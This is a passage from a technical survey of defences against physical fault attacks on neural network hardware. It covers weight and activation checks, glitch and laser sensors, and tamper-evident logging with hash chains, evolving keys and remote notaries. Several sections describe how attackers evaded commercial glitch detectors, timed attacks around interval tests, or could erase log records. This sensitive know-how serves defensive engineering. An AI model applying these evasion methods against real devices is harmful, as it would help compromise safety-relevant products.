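| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AlexNet | 1 | 66% | 3.6% | 53% |
| AlexNet | 10 | 100% | 19.8% | 78% |
| VGG | 1 | 64.3% | 6% | 64% |
| VGG | 10 | 99.9% | 23.3% | 81% |
| GoogleNet | 1 | 83.5% | 5.4% | 90% |
| GoogleNet | 10 | 100% | 33.8% | 94% |

The activation detector missed about a fifth of the harmful cases when Köylü and colleagues tested it with ten faults in AlexNet. The answer changed in 14% of runs, and in 3.1% of runs it changed without an alarm. They conclude that the detector finds at least 96% of the faults that affect the answer, but they misread their "coverage" measure, which also counts undetected faults that did no harm, and most faults were harmless. The single-fault figures are rough because only 17 to 30 runs per network gave a changed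 answer. False alarm rates were 1.6% to 3.8%.

The reference-image detector raised no false alarms and detected practically every harmful fault, but the experiment made this almost inevitable. For each image, the researchers compared the scores of the intact and damaged networks, and a fault that changes the label must also change the scores. In a product, the reference image stays the same while the real inputs vary, so a fault may affect the results for real inputs without changing the reference image's scores. The detection rates of 64% to 84% for single faults are more informative because they measure how often a random fault changes the scores of a given image.

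Running the reference image after every real input doubles the run time. Köylü and colleagues suggest running it only when the activation detector raises an alarm, but they did not test this combination. It would eliminate false alarms but would still miss everything that detector misses. Alternatively, the device can run the reference image at fixed intervals.

### What a test at intervals can find

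Suppose a device classifies 100 images per second and runs a reference image once a minute. A pulse corrupts the stored weights 20 seconds after a test. The device may then produce as many as 4,000 wrong answers before the next test, which can still find the damage.

If the pulse instead corrupts one computation, the network works normally again by the next test. The test would detect the fault only if the pulse hit the test run itself, a chance of about 1 in 6,000 for a randomly timed pulse.

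An attacker who repeats a transient fault for every real image, for example by aiming a laser at flash reads, can pause during the test if the test's timing is predictable. Running the test at random times would make this harder.

### Test images after uncertain answers

In *DOC*, Turco, Bellarmino and colleagues (2025) reduce the number of tests by running them only when the network's confidence is low. The device first sums the activations after each convolutional layer and raises an alarm if a sum is more than six standard deviations above the mean. It then compares the two highest scores of the last layer. If they are close, it runs a set of test images and raises an alarm if any is mislabeled. The reasoning is that faults missed by the first check mostly change answers that were already uncertain.

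The developer simulates faults and first selects the test image that reveals the most of them, then the image that reveals the most of the remaining faults, and so on. If image A reveals faults 1, 2 and 3, B reveals 3 and 4, and C reveals 4 and 5, the developer picks A and then C.

Researchers simulated 4,160 permanent faults in the 32-bit weights of a ResNet-20, a small image classifier with ten classes. Of these faults, 645 caused at least one wrong answer on the evaluation images.

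| Test images | Wrong answers covered | Dangerous faults covered | Added run time (arithmetic) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 98.53% | 17.22% | Not reported |
| 1 | 99.11% | 51.32% | 5.5% |
| 5 | 99.62% | 86.75% | 28% |
| 9 | 99.66% | 91.67% | 50% |
| 21 | 99.67% | 92.50% | 116% |

The 99.67% figure depends mainly on the first step. A flip in the top exponent bit makes the answer wrong for most images, so a few such faults cause nearly all the wrong answers, and these faults are also the easiest to detect. Most of the dangerous faults change only a few answers, and an attacker who wants to stay unnoticed would choose one of these. For that attacker, the more relevant figure is 92.5%, which means about 48 of the 645 faults went undetected.

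About 5.5% of ordinary answers are uncertain enough to trigger the test images. Running 21 images each time therefore adds more overhead on average than running one reference image after every answer. Five images look like a better compromise.

The results may also be worse for other faults, because the researchers kept separate images for evaluation but apparently used the same simulated faults to select the test images and to evaluate them. An 8-bit network has no exponent bits, so the first step would probably contribute much less. Turco and colleagues say a version for quantised networks is in development.

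### Running all or part of the network twice

The device can also run each real input twice and compare the answers. This detects a transient fault that hits only one run, but detecting damaged weights also requires a second copy of them.

A smaller second network reduces the overhead. Ahmadi and colleagues report that DeepDyve, which takes this approach, detects 75% to 99% of faults and adds 6% to 37% to the run time. The two networks' outputs can differ even without a fault, because the smaller network only approximates the larger one.

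*Runtime Fault Injection Detection for FPGA-based DNN Execution Using Siamese Path Verification*, by Feng, Ye and colleagues, presents a method that duplicates only selected neurons. Each copy has the same weights and inputs as the original, so both should give the same value. Two more neurons in the network compare them by computing the original minus the copy and the copy minus the original. If a fault changes the original from 39 to 47, the differences are 8 and −8. ReLU keeps the 8 but turns the −8 into zero, so the method needs both differences to detect changes in either direction. Later layers pass the 8 to an additional output, where any value other than zero raises an alarm. Zero weights stop the added neurons from affecting the existing ones, so the network needs no retraining.

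The team tested the method on a digit classifier with three fully connected layers on a Virtex-7 FPGA. Without protection, changing the largest 7% of the weights could reduce its accuracy below 50%. The recommended version copies 20% of the weights in the first two layers and 60% in the last, or about 20% overall. It took over 60% less time than duplicating the whole network.

This leaves about 80% of the weights unprotected. Feng and colleagues chose to copy neurons with many large weights and also attacked large weights, which favours the method. An attacker who knows which neurons have copies could target the others. The team suggests choosing a new random set of neurons each time the device loads the network, but did not test this. They also appear to assume that the copied weights are safe, since they report accuracies and not detection rates.

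### Checking the order of instructions

Faults that disrupt a program's sequence of steps need a different check. A compiler divides a program into basic blocks, which are stretches of instructions with no jumps in between. In *Accuracy-Area Efficient Online Fault Detection for Robust Neural Network Software-Embedded Microcontrollers*, Chang, Oh and Park number each block and make the program report that number when the block ends. A detector compares the reported sequence with those from correct runs.

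In simulation, the detector found every control-flow error and raised no false alarms. The program file grew by 14.4%. The network had only one hidden layer of eight neurons, and the researchers altered the reported data instead of disturbing a chip. The detector would also need to run on its own processor core or another device, which the team left to future work.

Comparing complete sequences probably becomes impractical for larger networks. If ReLU uses a jump for each neuron, eight neurons allow up to 256 valid sequences, depending on which totals are negative. A layer with 1,000 neurons allows up to about 10³⁰¹.

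The more common method, control-flow integrity, checks only whether each jump leads to a permitted block. Ahmadi and colleagues point out that it misses faults that lead to another permitted block. The shortened loop in Gaine and colleagues' attack is an example. The program is permitted to leave the loop, since it has to do so after the last filter, but the attack made it leave too early. Counting the repetitions would detect this, because a layer with 32 filters should make 32 passes. Neither method detects a skipped addition in the middle of a block, because the order of blocks stays the same. An FPGA circuit without instructions has no sequence of blocks to check.

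Writing these checks by hand is slow and error-prone. *SecSwift a Compiler Based Framework for Software Countermeasures in Cybersecurity* (2026) describes a tool that adds software countermeasures during compilation. A device can also send a record of its control flow to an outside verifier, so the check doesn't depend on the attacked chip.

### Checks from outside the chip

A manufacturer that buys a closed accelerator can't add checksums or block numbers to it. Kučerák and colleagues propose three host-side measures for the Neural Compute Stick.

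The simplest check is a watchdog timer, which detects a missing answer when inference takes slightly more than the longest normal time. In the experiments, a watchdog with a five-second limit restored the stick after every hang by switching its USB power off and on.

The researchers propose checking for lasting collapses by running a reference image at intervals, and reloading the network if the result is wrong. They recommend using several images or comparing the raw scores. One image checked only by label would miss about 23% of the less obvious collapses. If misses were independent across images, three images would miss about 1%.

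The same test is much less likely to detect small corruptions. A fault that changes two labels in 512 has only a 0.4% chance of changing the label of a given reference image, so a test with 20 images would detect it less than 8% of the time. To catch such faults, Kučerák and colleagues propose running each input on two accelerators to detect a disagreement, or on three to decide by majority vote. If a pulse damages one accelerator, the others still serve as a reference. They consider the extra accelerators justified only for products with strict safety limits, and they did not test this proposal.

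### Methods, faults and costs

| Method | Faults it can detect | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stored column sums | Damaged weights and wrong arithmetic in linear layers, including transient faults | About one extra neuron per layer |
| Activation equations | Faults inside sigmoid, tanh or ReLU | 29% more time for sigmoid on an FPGA; 100% for ReLU on a microcontroller |
| Randomised repetition | Single transient faults in the repeated step | At least double the work for that step |
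| Reference image | Persistent faults that change its scores | 100% more time after every answer; less at intervals |
| Test images after uncertain answers | Persistent faults that change the label of a test image | About 5.5% more time per image in the set |
| Second run on the same chip | Transient faults that affect one run | 100% more time |
| Siamese paths | Differences between selected neurons and their copies | About 20% more weights in the tested version, plus comparison neurons |
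| Control-flow signatures | Blocks that run in the wrong order or too few times | 14.4% larger program, plus a separate detector |
| Watchdog | Hangs and crashes | Almost none |
| Second accelerator | Persistent and transient faults that affect one chip | A second chip |

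## Can sensors and hardware counters detect the disturbance itself?

A sensor on the chip can measure supply voltage, clock timing or light reaching the silicon, and raise an alarm when the reading is abnormal. It needs no information about the network, and it can detect a disturbance that leaves every weight and answer correct. But you can't tell from the alarm whether the disturbance did damage, so the device still has to discard the current answer and check or reload its weights.

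### A signal path that fails first

Clock and voltage glitches both leave signals too little time to settle before the next tick. Askeland, Nikova and Nikov, in *Who Watches the Watchers*, give the approximate delay of a logic gate as

t = C × V / (k × (V − V_T)²),

where V is the supply voltage, V_T is the voltage at which the transistor starts to conduct, C is the electrical load on the gate and k is a property of the transistor. If V_T is 0.4 V, lowering the supply from 1.0 V to 0.9 V makes the gate about 30% slower.

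A timing detector contains a signal path that is slower than any path in the real circuit. At every clock tick, a register inverts its output. The new value travels to a comparison gate along a direct wire and through the slow path, a long chain of gates. If the delayed copy hasn't arrived by the next tick, the two copies differ and the detector raises an alarm.

Suppose clock ticks are 10 nanoseconds apart, the slowest path in the computation takes 7 nanoseconds and the detector's path takes 8. A drop to 0.9 V stretches these delays to 9.1 and 10.4 nanoseconds. The computation is still correct, but the detector's signal arrives too late and triggers the alarm. In an FPGA test by Askeland and colleagues, detectors began raising alarms when a glitch shortened the time between ticks to about 6.5 nanoseconds, while the encryption circuit beside them failed only below about 5.8 nanoseconds.

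Chips vary in speed, so the delay has to be adjustable. Intel has built such a detector into its Core processors since the 12th generation and calibrates the delay during manufacturing. Nordic Semiconductor's *Glitch detector*, part of a microcontroller datasheet, also describes detectors tuned to trigger before the logic fails, but this is the manufacturer's claim.

### Voltage, clock, light and electromagnetic sensors

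Other sensors measure the disturbance more directly. *Voltage glitch detectors* (Rueger, Seward and Yuan, 2025), a Silicon Labs patent, describes an analogue circuit that smooths out rapid changes in a copy of the supply voltage, so that the copy can serve as a reference for the actual voltage.

A clock monitor can use a faster clock to measure the time between ticks. *System Clock and Power Supply Cross-Checking for Glitch Detection* (Luo, Luo and Fei, 2016) instead checks the clock against the power supply on an FPGA, and reports a very high detection rate for very fast clock glitches.

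Light sensors detect light on a chip that should be dark inside its package. Bulk-current sensors can measure the current that a laser drives through the silicon beneath the transistors.

A timing detector may also react to a nearby electromagnetic pulse, since such pulses cause much the same faults as clock and voltage glitches. However, according to *Electromagnetic fault injection* (2014), the pulses could bypass some defences against those glitches. A pulse doesn't have to pass through the clock or supply pins, and it may not reach the detector.

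| Sensor | What it measures | What can escape it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Timing detector | Whether a deliberately slow signal arrives in time | Faults elsewhere on the chip; some extremely short glitches |
| Voltage sensor | Rapid changes in one supply line | Glitches on other supply lines; local pulses |
| Clock monitor | Time between ticks | Faults that leave the clock intact, such as laser faults |
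| Light sensor | Light on the chip | A laser spot away from the sensor; all glitches |
| Bulk-current sensor | Current that a laser creates in the silicon | Faults without such a current, such as clock glitches |

### Public tests of a commercial chip

The most detailed public tests are of the RP2350, a general-purpose microcontroller with four timing detectors at different places on the chip. According to the datasheet text in *RP2350 as a Controlled Glitching Platform*, the detectors respond within one clock cycle, and their delay can be set from 75% to 120% of the shortest normal clock period.

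IOActive's *Characterizing the Raspberry Pico 2 FI Countermeasures* (2025) measured the effect of the detectors' four sensitivity settings. The security company briefly short-circuited the processor's power supply while the chip ran a counting loop. An attempt succeeded if the count was wrong and no detector triggered.

| Sensitivity setting | Undetected faults per attempt |
| --- | --- |
| 0 (lowest) | Up to almost 14% |
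| 1 | Much the same as at 0; no glitch detected |
| 2 | Up to nearly 7% |
| 3 (highest) | About 0.00016%, or 1 in 625,000 |

These figures are shares of all attempts, including those that had no effect or crashed the chip, so the share of faults that escaped detection is higher.

At 30 attempts per second, even the highest setting would let a fault through after just under six hours on average. IOActive had ideal conditions, with a precise trigger, fast restarts and a vulnerable instruction that ran every few clock cycles. It estimates that an attack on a real product with additional software defences might take several months.

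Attackers also found ways around the detectors. In a public contest, the manufacturer offered $20,000 for extracting a secret from the chip. Raspberry Pi's *Security through transparency* describes the four winning entries and another attack by Hextree, a team that the company had hired to evaluate the chip. One winner read the memory with an ion beam. The other four attacks used faults:

- Aedan Cullen disturbed a supply pin that the detectors don't monitor.
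- Marius Muench glitched the main supply while the chip was running its USB bootloader. Muench, Cullen and colleagues (2025), in *Security through Transparency*, explain that the detectors' calibration is for a 150 MHz clock and the bootloader uses a slower one. With more time between ticks, the delayed signal can presumably arrive in time despite the glitch.
- Kévin Courdesses ground away part of the package and fired a laser at the back of the chip.
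- Hextree used electromagnetic pulses that were too local to disturb the detectors.

Raspberry Pi afterwards lowered its estimate of the detectors' effectiveness. Muench and colleagues report that later revisions of the chip fixed the weaknesses behind all four fault attacks. Placing more detectors closer together would leave smaller gaps where a local pulse could go undetected.

None of these attacks targeted a neural network. *BarkBeetle* (2025) used voltage glitches against a decision tree on the RP2350, but the researchers had switched off the glitch detection.

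A detector can also miss a glitch that reaches it. Askeland and colleagues tested three published designs and found that each missed some extremely short glitches, or pairs of glitches, because its gates couldn't respond in time. When the glitches came from a separate board, as they would in a real attack, at most about half of the single glitches at any setting caused an undetected fault in the weakest design. Lowering the supply voltage raised this to almost 100%. A voltage sensor beside the timing detector might have detected the lower voltage. The attacks also require control of the clock signal, which is harder to get on a chip that generates its own clock.

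### The MIT and Northeastern accelerator

Maji, Lee and colleagues at MIT and Northeastern University built a chip that uses one small encryption circuit both to check the network's weights and to sense electromagnetic pulses (*An Energy-Efficient Neural Network Accelerator with Improved Protections Against Fault-Attacks*). They designed it for a smart card that recognises its owner's thumbprint. The card loads the network from external memory, and an attacker could corrupt the data on the way to the chip.

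To prepare the weights, the developer replaces the lowest bit of each 8-bit weight with a parity bit. The weight 13, for example, is 00001101. Its first seven bits contain two ones, so the last bit becomes 0 and the weight becomes 12. The team reports that this has almost no effect on accuracy.

The developer then takes 64 weights at a time and puts their top bits in one row, their second bits in the next, and so on. The rows are encrypted with Craft, a lightweight cipher. The chip decrypts them and checks the parity of all 64 weights. If an attacker changes an encrypted row, it decrypts to random-looking bits, and about half of the parity checks fail. The chance that all 64 pass is 1 in 2⁶⁴.

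The parity bits take no extra space, while a separate 64-bit tag for each block would add 12.5%. The encryption also depends on the memory address, so an attacker can't move a valid block elsewhere. An older block from the same address would presumably still pass if the key hadn't changed. The chip checks the network's inputs in the same way.

During inference, the cipher keeps running beside the network as a sensor. Parity bits check its internal state, and a mismatch raises an alarm. The idea is that a pulse strong enough to disturb the multipliers will almost certainly disturb the cipher too, so multiplication, ReLU and the other steps don't need separate checks. After an alarm, the system can repeat the transfer or the computation, and it alerts the user if the errors continue.

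The researchers first switched the protections off and searched for the position where a probe 4 mm across did the most harm. They then switched the protections on and attacked the weights, the inputs and the computation 100,000 times each. The chip detected all 300,000 attacks. The attacks on the weights concentrated on the biases, which had the greatest effect on accuracy.

With no misses in 100,000 attacks, the true miss rate for attacks on the computation is probably below 3 in 100,000, but only for similar pulses. Maji and colleagues chose the probe's position for its effect on the unprotected network. An attacker who knew the design would look for a position that disturbs the multipliers without disturbing the cipher, probably using a smaller probe or a laser. The team describes the sensor as a defence against "coarse-grained" attacks and did not test it against such localized ones.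 They also give no false alarm rate.

The protections add 5.9% to the chip area. They also raise the energy per multiply-and-add by 37%, from 1.37 to 1.88 picojoules, which matters more in a battery-powered device. For comparison, the team lists a bulk-current laser sensor for an encryption chip that added 28% to the area but only 0.3% to the energy. *An Energy-efficient Neural Network Accelerator With Improved Resilience Against Fault Attacks*, the journal version of the work, also considers clock glitches.

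### A neural network that recognises glitches

A voltage glitch also distorts the clock signal. In *Machine Learning-Based Detection of Glitch Attacks in Clock Signal Data*, Gambra, Chatterjee and colleagues trained a small neural network to recognise this distortion. They ran 10,488 trials on one microcontroller board, varying the timing, depth and length of the glitch, and recorded the clock signal with an oscilloscope. About 93% of the trials had no visible effect, 6% restarted the chip and 1.35% (about 140) caused a fault.

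The network sorts recordings into "no glitch", "glitch" and "glitch with restart". Averaged over ten training runs, it was 99.2% accurate:

| Actual case | Correctly recognised |
| --- | --- |
| No glitch | 100% |
| Glitch without restart | 99.91% |
| Glitch with restart | 96.82% |

The task was easier than it would be in a product. To balance the three groups, the researchers kept only glitches within a narrow band of power and removed the weaker restart cases. This left a wide gap between "glitch" and "restart". It also excluded the weakest glitches, which look most like normal operation, and most of the power range in which faults had occurred.

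The result for clean recordings looks perfect, but it is based on only about 450 of them. Each recording covers 8 microseconds, so a device that monitored its clock continuously would have to classify 125,000 recordings per second. Even an error rate of one in a million clean recordings would mean a false alarm every eight seconds.

The network has roughly 260,000 weights, more than three times as many as the clothing classifier that Gaine and colleagues attacked. The 16 MHz microcontroller in the test could not run it 125,000 times per second, so continuous monitoring would need separate hardware. Gambra and colleagues suggest real-time detection as a possible improvement.

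### Performance counters, temperature and power

Many processors already count events such as executed instructions and memory errors, and measure their own temperature and power. Two proposals would place a second chip on top of or beneath the AI chip to monitor such readings.

*3D Guard-Layer* (Kurshan, Xie and Franzon, 2025) presents an architecture for detecting such disturbances and lists electromagnetic pulses and voltage glitches among the threats. But its examples of what the hardware sensors would detect are malware and floods of network traffic. For hardware attacks, the design relies on a "shadow" model that takes over from the main chip. An electromagnetic pulse might well reach both chips if one is stacked on the other.

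In *Enhancing Edge AI System Security with a Stacked Hardware Security Controller*, Benda, Kurshan and Franzon (2026) report measurements from an Nvidia L40S, a graphics processor that can draw 350 watts, rather than from a stacked chip. Software read 20 values ten times per second while the processor was idle or running one of five programs: training, inference, a simulated cryptocurrency miner, bulk data copying, and Rowhammer. Average power, temperature, clock speed and data traffic were enough to tell the six cases apart.

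The experiment injected no physical faults. Rowhammer could in principle have flipped bits, but the memory-error counters stayed at zero throughout. The program was detectable by its power use, which was 237 watts at full utilisation compared with 349 for training. The readings therefore revealed an unusual program rather than an error in a normal one.

A single short fault would barely show in such readings. The longest glitch in the experiment by Gambra and colleagues lasted 88 nanoseconds. If a glitch cut off all power to a 349-watt processor for that long, the average over a tenth of a second would fall by 0.0003 watts. Temperature changes even more slowly, and took about two minutes to level off during training. A network with damaged weights still does the same number of multiplications, so its power use would probably change very little.

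Counters are more useful if the device reads them after every inference. A burst of corrected memory errors may reveal Rowhammer. A count of executed instructions, like a measurement of run time, could reveal a layer cut short but is unlikely to reveal a single skipped instruction.

### Failed attempts and false alarms

The main advantage of sensors is that they can reveal an attack before it succeeds. Finding a working glitch takes trial and error. The trials by Gambra and colleagues produced about 73 failed attempts for every fault. If a sensor flagged just 5% of failed attempts, independently of one another, the chance that 73 of them would raise no alarm would be about 2%. Checks of weights or answers would miss most failed attempts, because these usually leave both unchanged.

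Better search methods reduce this advantage. *GlitchLab* (2026) describes an automatic optimiser that uses the result of each attempt to choose the next. It found a working voltage glitch in every series of tests on three chips of the same model, while the comparison methods failed on one of the target programs and needed far more attempts on the others. An attacker can also search on a spare device.

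Early warnings help only if the device counts them. IOActive's six-hour estimate is for a chip that restarts after each attempt and lets the attacker try again. A device that locked itself after ten alarms would stop such an attack early if it stored the count where a restart couldn't erase it, but ten false alarms would also lock it.

A timing detector can raise false alarms because it responds to anything that slows the chip's gates enough. Heat and ageing usually slow them, and a noisy power supply does so for short periods. In the example above, with the detector's path at 8 nanoseconds, the gates would have to become 25% slower to trigger it. Lengthening the path to 9.5 nanoseconds would catch smaller glitches, but a slowdown of just over 5% would then trigger the detector. An old device on a hot day might slow that much when a motor starts on the same battery.

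The published tests provide little evidence of how often needless restarts happen. IOActive powered its chip from an external laboratory supply, so its results don't show whether the highest sensitivity setting is practical in a product. A needless restart is a minor nuisance in a door lock but could be dangerous in a drone.

Turning detectors off to save power can leave another gap. Nordic Semiconductor tells developers to disable its voltage glitch detectors when they aren't in use. A developer who did this between inferences would leave the loaded network unguarded. On the Neural Compute Stick, pulses during idle time caused as many lasting collapses as pulses during inference.

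## What should a device log, and when can the log be trusted?

An alarm seldom shows what caused it. Radiation and electrical noise occasionally flip a bit in any chip, a random fault called a soft error. A weight check fails in the same way whether a stray particle or a laser changed the weight. Rahaman and colleagues designed their detector to treat attacks and accidental hardware faults alike. Telling them apart requires a history of events, so the device has to keep one.

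### Random errors and attacks over time

An attacker's attempts come in bursts, unlike random errors, which are mostly independent. Suppose a device averages one unexplained restart or failed check a month, or λ = 1/720 per hour. If these events are independent, the chance of three or more in a given hour is about λ³/6, or 1 in 2 billion, which comes to about 1 in 250,000 over a year. Three in one hour are therefore strong evidence of a common cause, although about four devices in a fleet of a million would still have such an hour each year by chance.

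An attacker who searches for a working glitch on the device itself usually leaves a cluster of events. In the trials by Gambra and colleagues, the chip restarted four or five times for every fault. But an attacker who practises on a spare device may need only one attempt on the real one, and a single event looks like a soft error.

A common cause doesn't have to be an attack, so the log should also help to rule out innocent explanations.

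| Pattern in the log | Possible attack | Possible innocent cause |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One failed check, nothing else | A single well-prepared fault | Soft error |
| Dozens of restarts and voltage alarms within minutes | Search for a working glitch | Loose battery contact or failing power supply |
| The same block of weights fails after every reload | Pulses at a fixed position | Defective memory cell |
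| Alarms always at the same step of an inference | Glitches timed to that step | Voltage dip when the accelerator starts |
| Alarms only when the case is open | Attack with a probe or laser | Repair |

### Fields of a useful record

A record of 64 bytes can hold enough to distinguish many of these cases. The layout below is an illustration, not a standard.

| Field | Bytes | Use |
| --- | --- | --- |
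| Entry counter | 4 | Reveals missing entries |
| Boot number | 4 | Reveals restarts |
| Time since boot | 4 | Shows how close together events were |
| Firmware hash, shortened | 8 | Identifies the program |
| Model hash, shortened | 8 | Identifies the weights |
| Detector and event code | 2 | Shows which check raised the alarm |
| Layer | 2 | Locates the fault in the network |
| Score and threshold | 4 | Shows how clear the alarm was |
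| Sensor state | 6 | Voltage, temperature, case switch |
| Answer and its confidence | 4 | Shows what the device reported |
| Action taken | 2 | Reload, restart, answer withheld |
| Authentication tag | 16 | Protects the record against changes |

The two hashes should come from the last completed check of the memory, because a version number copied from a settings file would stay the same after an attack. Eight bytes are enough to tell versions apart, and the device can store the full hashes once per boot.

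Many small devices have no reliable clock, but they can still order events by boot number and time since boot. When the device next connects, a server can add the date. If the detector can point to a layer, as BARE-AI does with its Activation Shift Index, the device can record that layer's number in the layer field.

### How much to keep

A camera that classifies 30 images per second and logs 64 bytes per inference produces 1,920 bytes per second, or about 166 MB a day. The microcontroller that Gaine and colleagues attacked has 512 KB of flash, which the log would fill in four and a half minutes even if the flash held nothing else.

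A rolling buffer needs far less space. The device keeps only the last ten seconds of records in RAM (300 records, or 19.2 kB), and each new record overwrites the oldest. When a detector raises an alarm, the device copies the buffer to permanent storage, preferably along with the records from the next few seconds.

A ten-second buffer is too short if the detector is slow. A weight check that runs once a minute may find a fault that is already 60 seconds old, and the buffer will no longer contain the moment of the attack. A one-minute buffer would take 115 kB, nearly all of that microcontroller's 128 KB of RAM. Logging the time of each passed check takes less memory. If a check then fails, every answer since the last passed check is suspect.

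A buffer that the device saves only after an alarm also leaves no record of an attack that no detector noticed. Logging a short summary every minute would preserve some evidence of these attacks and take 92 kB a day. Each summary could hold the number of inferences, restarts and alarms, and how often the network gave its most common answers. A series of summaries could reveal the less obvious collapses of the Neural Compute Stick, in which it output one class far too often.

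If a device overwrites its oldest saved buffers when storage is full, an attacker can erase the record of a real attack by triggering harmless alarms. One megabyte holds about 50 buffers, so 50 such alarms are enough. Keeping the earliest buffers and a count of later alarms prevents this.

### A hash chain and a key that changes

An intruder who gets into the device will want to remove the entries about the intrusion. A hash chain links the entries so that a change to one affects all later ones. If eᵢ is entry number i and H is a cryptographic hash function, each chain value is

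hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ eᵢ),

where ‖ means that one value follows the other. If somebody changes entry 600 in a log of 1,000, the stored values from h₆₀₀ to h₁₀₀₀ no longer match. But an intruder who can write to the log can simply compute those 401 values again. A plain chain therefore exposes tampering only if somebody else holds a copy of a later value.

A secret key that the device replaces after every entry removes this weakness. The device and the manufacturer start with the same key K₁. For each entry, the device

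1. computes a tag from the entry, the previous tag and the current key, tagᵢ = MAC(Kᵢ, tagᵢ₋₁ ‖ eᵢ), where MAC is a message authentication code;
2. computes the next key, Kᵢ₊₁ = H(Kᵢ);
3. erases Kᵢ.

An intruder who arrives after entry 1,000 finds only K₁₀₀₁. Altering entry 600 requires K₆₀₀, and computing that from K₁₀₀₁ would mean running the hash function backwards, which is infeasible. The manufacturer still has K₁, so it can compute every later key and check the whole log. *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (Beshane, 2026) cites a 1999 design of this kind by Schneier and Kelsey as a forerunner of today's audit logs for AI systems.

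| Intruder's action after entry 1,000 | What exposes it |
| --- | --- |
| Alters entry 600 | Tag 600 doesn't match |
| Deletes entry 600 | Tag 601 doesn't match, and the counter jumps |
| Adds false entries from 1,001 on | Nothing in the log, because the intruder has the current key |
| Cuts off entries 981 to 1,000 | Nothing in the log, because the other 980 are valid |
| Restores a full copy of the memory made at entry 980 | Nothing in the log, because the old key returns too |

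All of this depends on step 3. Flash memory can erase only large blocks at a time, so an old key may remain in flash long after the program stops using it. One remedy is to keep the entry keys in RAM and store only one starting key per boot, which the device replaces immediately after reading it.

### How to notice that the latest entries are missing

The latest entries describe the attack, and the chain alone doesn't protect them from deletion. After the cut in the table, the log looks as if the device stopped working at entry 980. The intruder can't fill the gap with harmless entries, because entry 981 needs K₉₈₁, which no longer exists. Someone who knows that there should be more entries will therefore see that some are missing.

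A protected counter is a hardware counter that can go up but never down. The device increments it with every log entry, so if the counter reads 1,000 and the log ends at entry 980, twenty entries are missing. The counter also reveals when an intruder has restored an old copy of the memory, provided the counter is outside the memory the intruder copied. The verifier should send a fresh random number with each request for the reading, and the protected part of the chip should sign the number and the reading together. Otherwise, an intruder could send an old reading.

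Acknowledgements from a remote server can also reveal missing entries. If the server has acknowledged entry 995 and the log ends at 980, at least 15 entries are missing. Entries after 995 could still be deleted unnoticed, so more frequent reports reduce how much an intruder can hide. If the server expects a message every hour, a missing one is worth investigating, though the cause may be a poor connection.

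*Accountability of Things* (Koisser and Sadeghi, 2023) combines a hash chain with such a server, called a notary. At the start of each period, such as an hour, the device picks a random starting value and sends it to the notary over an encrypted connection. Each time it logs an entry, the device overwrites the chain value, so the old values work much like the erased keys above. It can send entries in batches whenever it has a connection. The notary recomputes the chain and marks a batch as inconsistent if the result doesn't match.

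An intruder could still hold back the last batch and claim that nothing more happened in that hour. To prevent this, the device must send the notary a closing chain value at the end of each period. The intruder can't compute a valid value that leaves out entries from before the break-in.

### What the notary stores

The notary in this scheme receives only a hash and a timestamp for each entry, while the entries stay on the device. It sorts each hour's hashes by time, hashes neighbouring pairs together, and repeats this with the results until one value remains. Any later change to an entry would produce a different value.

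The hourly value would show only that something changed within the hour. The notary also keeps 16 secretly chosen bits for each of 4,096 slices of the hour, so an investigator can narrow a change down to a slice of 0.88 seconds. An intruder has a 1 in 65,536 chance of altering an entry without changing the bits for its slice, but the hourly value would still reveal the change.

The notary needs about 8 KB per device per hour, however many entries the device writes. In Koisser and Sadeghi's test, a 64-core server processed about 719,000 entries per second, enough for 24,000 cameras that each log 30 inferences per second. The device computes two hashes per entry. Sending a hash instead of the entry saves little traffic when entries are short, because a 32-byte hash is half the size of a 64-byte entry. A small device would do better to submit only alarms and summaries.

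A notary that holds only hashes can prove that an entry is missing but can't restore it, and Koisser and Sadeghi concede that an intruder can delete everything. Their partial solution is that when two devices interact, the other device gets a receipt containing the full entry and the notary's proof that the entry was part of the log. A door controller that keeps the receipts from a face-recognition camera could later prove which result the camera sent, even if the camera's log is gone.

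### Power loss before the device stores a record

An attacker who holds the device also controls its power. If a smart lock opens the door before writing the log entry, cutting the power in between leaves the door open and no record. Beshane describes the same problem in software that approves or refuses requests to an AI system, and concludes that no technique gives both an immediate answer and a record certain to survive a crash. The program must either wait until the record is stored before it answers or disclose that the record may be lost.

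His prototype lets the caller choose whether to wait until the record reaches permanent storage, and returns a signed receipt showing whether it had. On an Apple M4 Pro with four parallel threads, the median request took 0.14 milliseconds without waiting and 16 milliseconds with waiting. Waiting reduced the number of requests per second from about 27,200 to 240. With one thread, waiting took about 4 milliseconds.

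Figures measured on a laptop processor don't apply to a microcontroller that writes to its own flash, but the trade-off does. Few devices need to wait for a record to be stored at every inference. The lock can store a record before it opens the door, and a camera can store one before it reloads its weights. Both can keep routine records in the rolling buffer.

An attacker may also cut the power as soon as a voltage sensor raises an alarm. A capacitor can keep the chip running for a moment. Discharging 100 microfarads from 3.3 to 2.0 volts supplies

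½ × 0.0001 × (3.3² − 2.0²) = 0.00034 joules,

which runs a chip that draws 30 milliwatts for about 11 milliseconds. At an assumed writing speed of 100 kB per second, that is enough for 17 records but not for the 19.2 kB buffer, which would take 192 milliseconds. The alarm record should therefore go first.

A simpler measure works even if no record gets through. The device sets a marker in flash when it starts and clears it when it shuts down properly. If the marker is still set at the next start, the device logs that the last session ended without a proper shutdown.

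Power loss can also damage the log. When Beshane's prototype restarts, it discards an incomplete last record, but it will not open a log that has damage anywhere else or a gap in the numbering. That is sensible for an audit server, but a drone should keep the damaged log and begin a new one, because a drone that won't start with a damaged log gives an attacker an easy way to disable it. The prototype does not protect against someone who restores an older valid copy of the whole log, or against a dishonest key holder who shows different versions to different auditors.

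### TRACES: a log the device has to deliver

A log is useless if a compromised device never sends it. *TRACES* (Caulfield, Joia Neto et al., 2024) presents a system that lets a device run only if it delivers its log. The system works on ordinary microcontrollers with TrustZone-M, an ARM feature that divides the chip into a protected part and a normal part. Software in the normal part can't read or change anything in the protected part.

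The log records control flow, meaning the path that a program takes through its instructions:

1. Before deployment, a tool inserts a call to the protected logging code at each branch whose destination isn't fixed in advance.
2. A remote computer, the verifier, asks the device to run a program. The protected part hashes the normal part's entire program memory, locks it against changes and starts the program.
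3. At each of these branches, the protected part adds the destination to the log.
4. When the program ends, the log is full or a timer runs out, the protected part stops the program. It sends the log and the hash with an authentication code that depends on a secret key and a fresh number from the verifier.
5. It repeats the message until it receives an authenticated reply. The reply tells it to continue, to finish, or to carry out a repair such as erasing the program.

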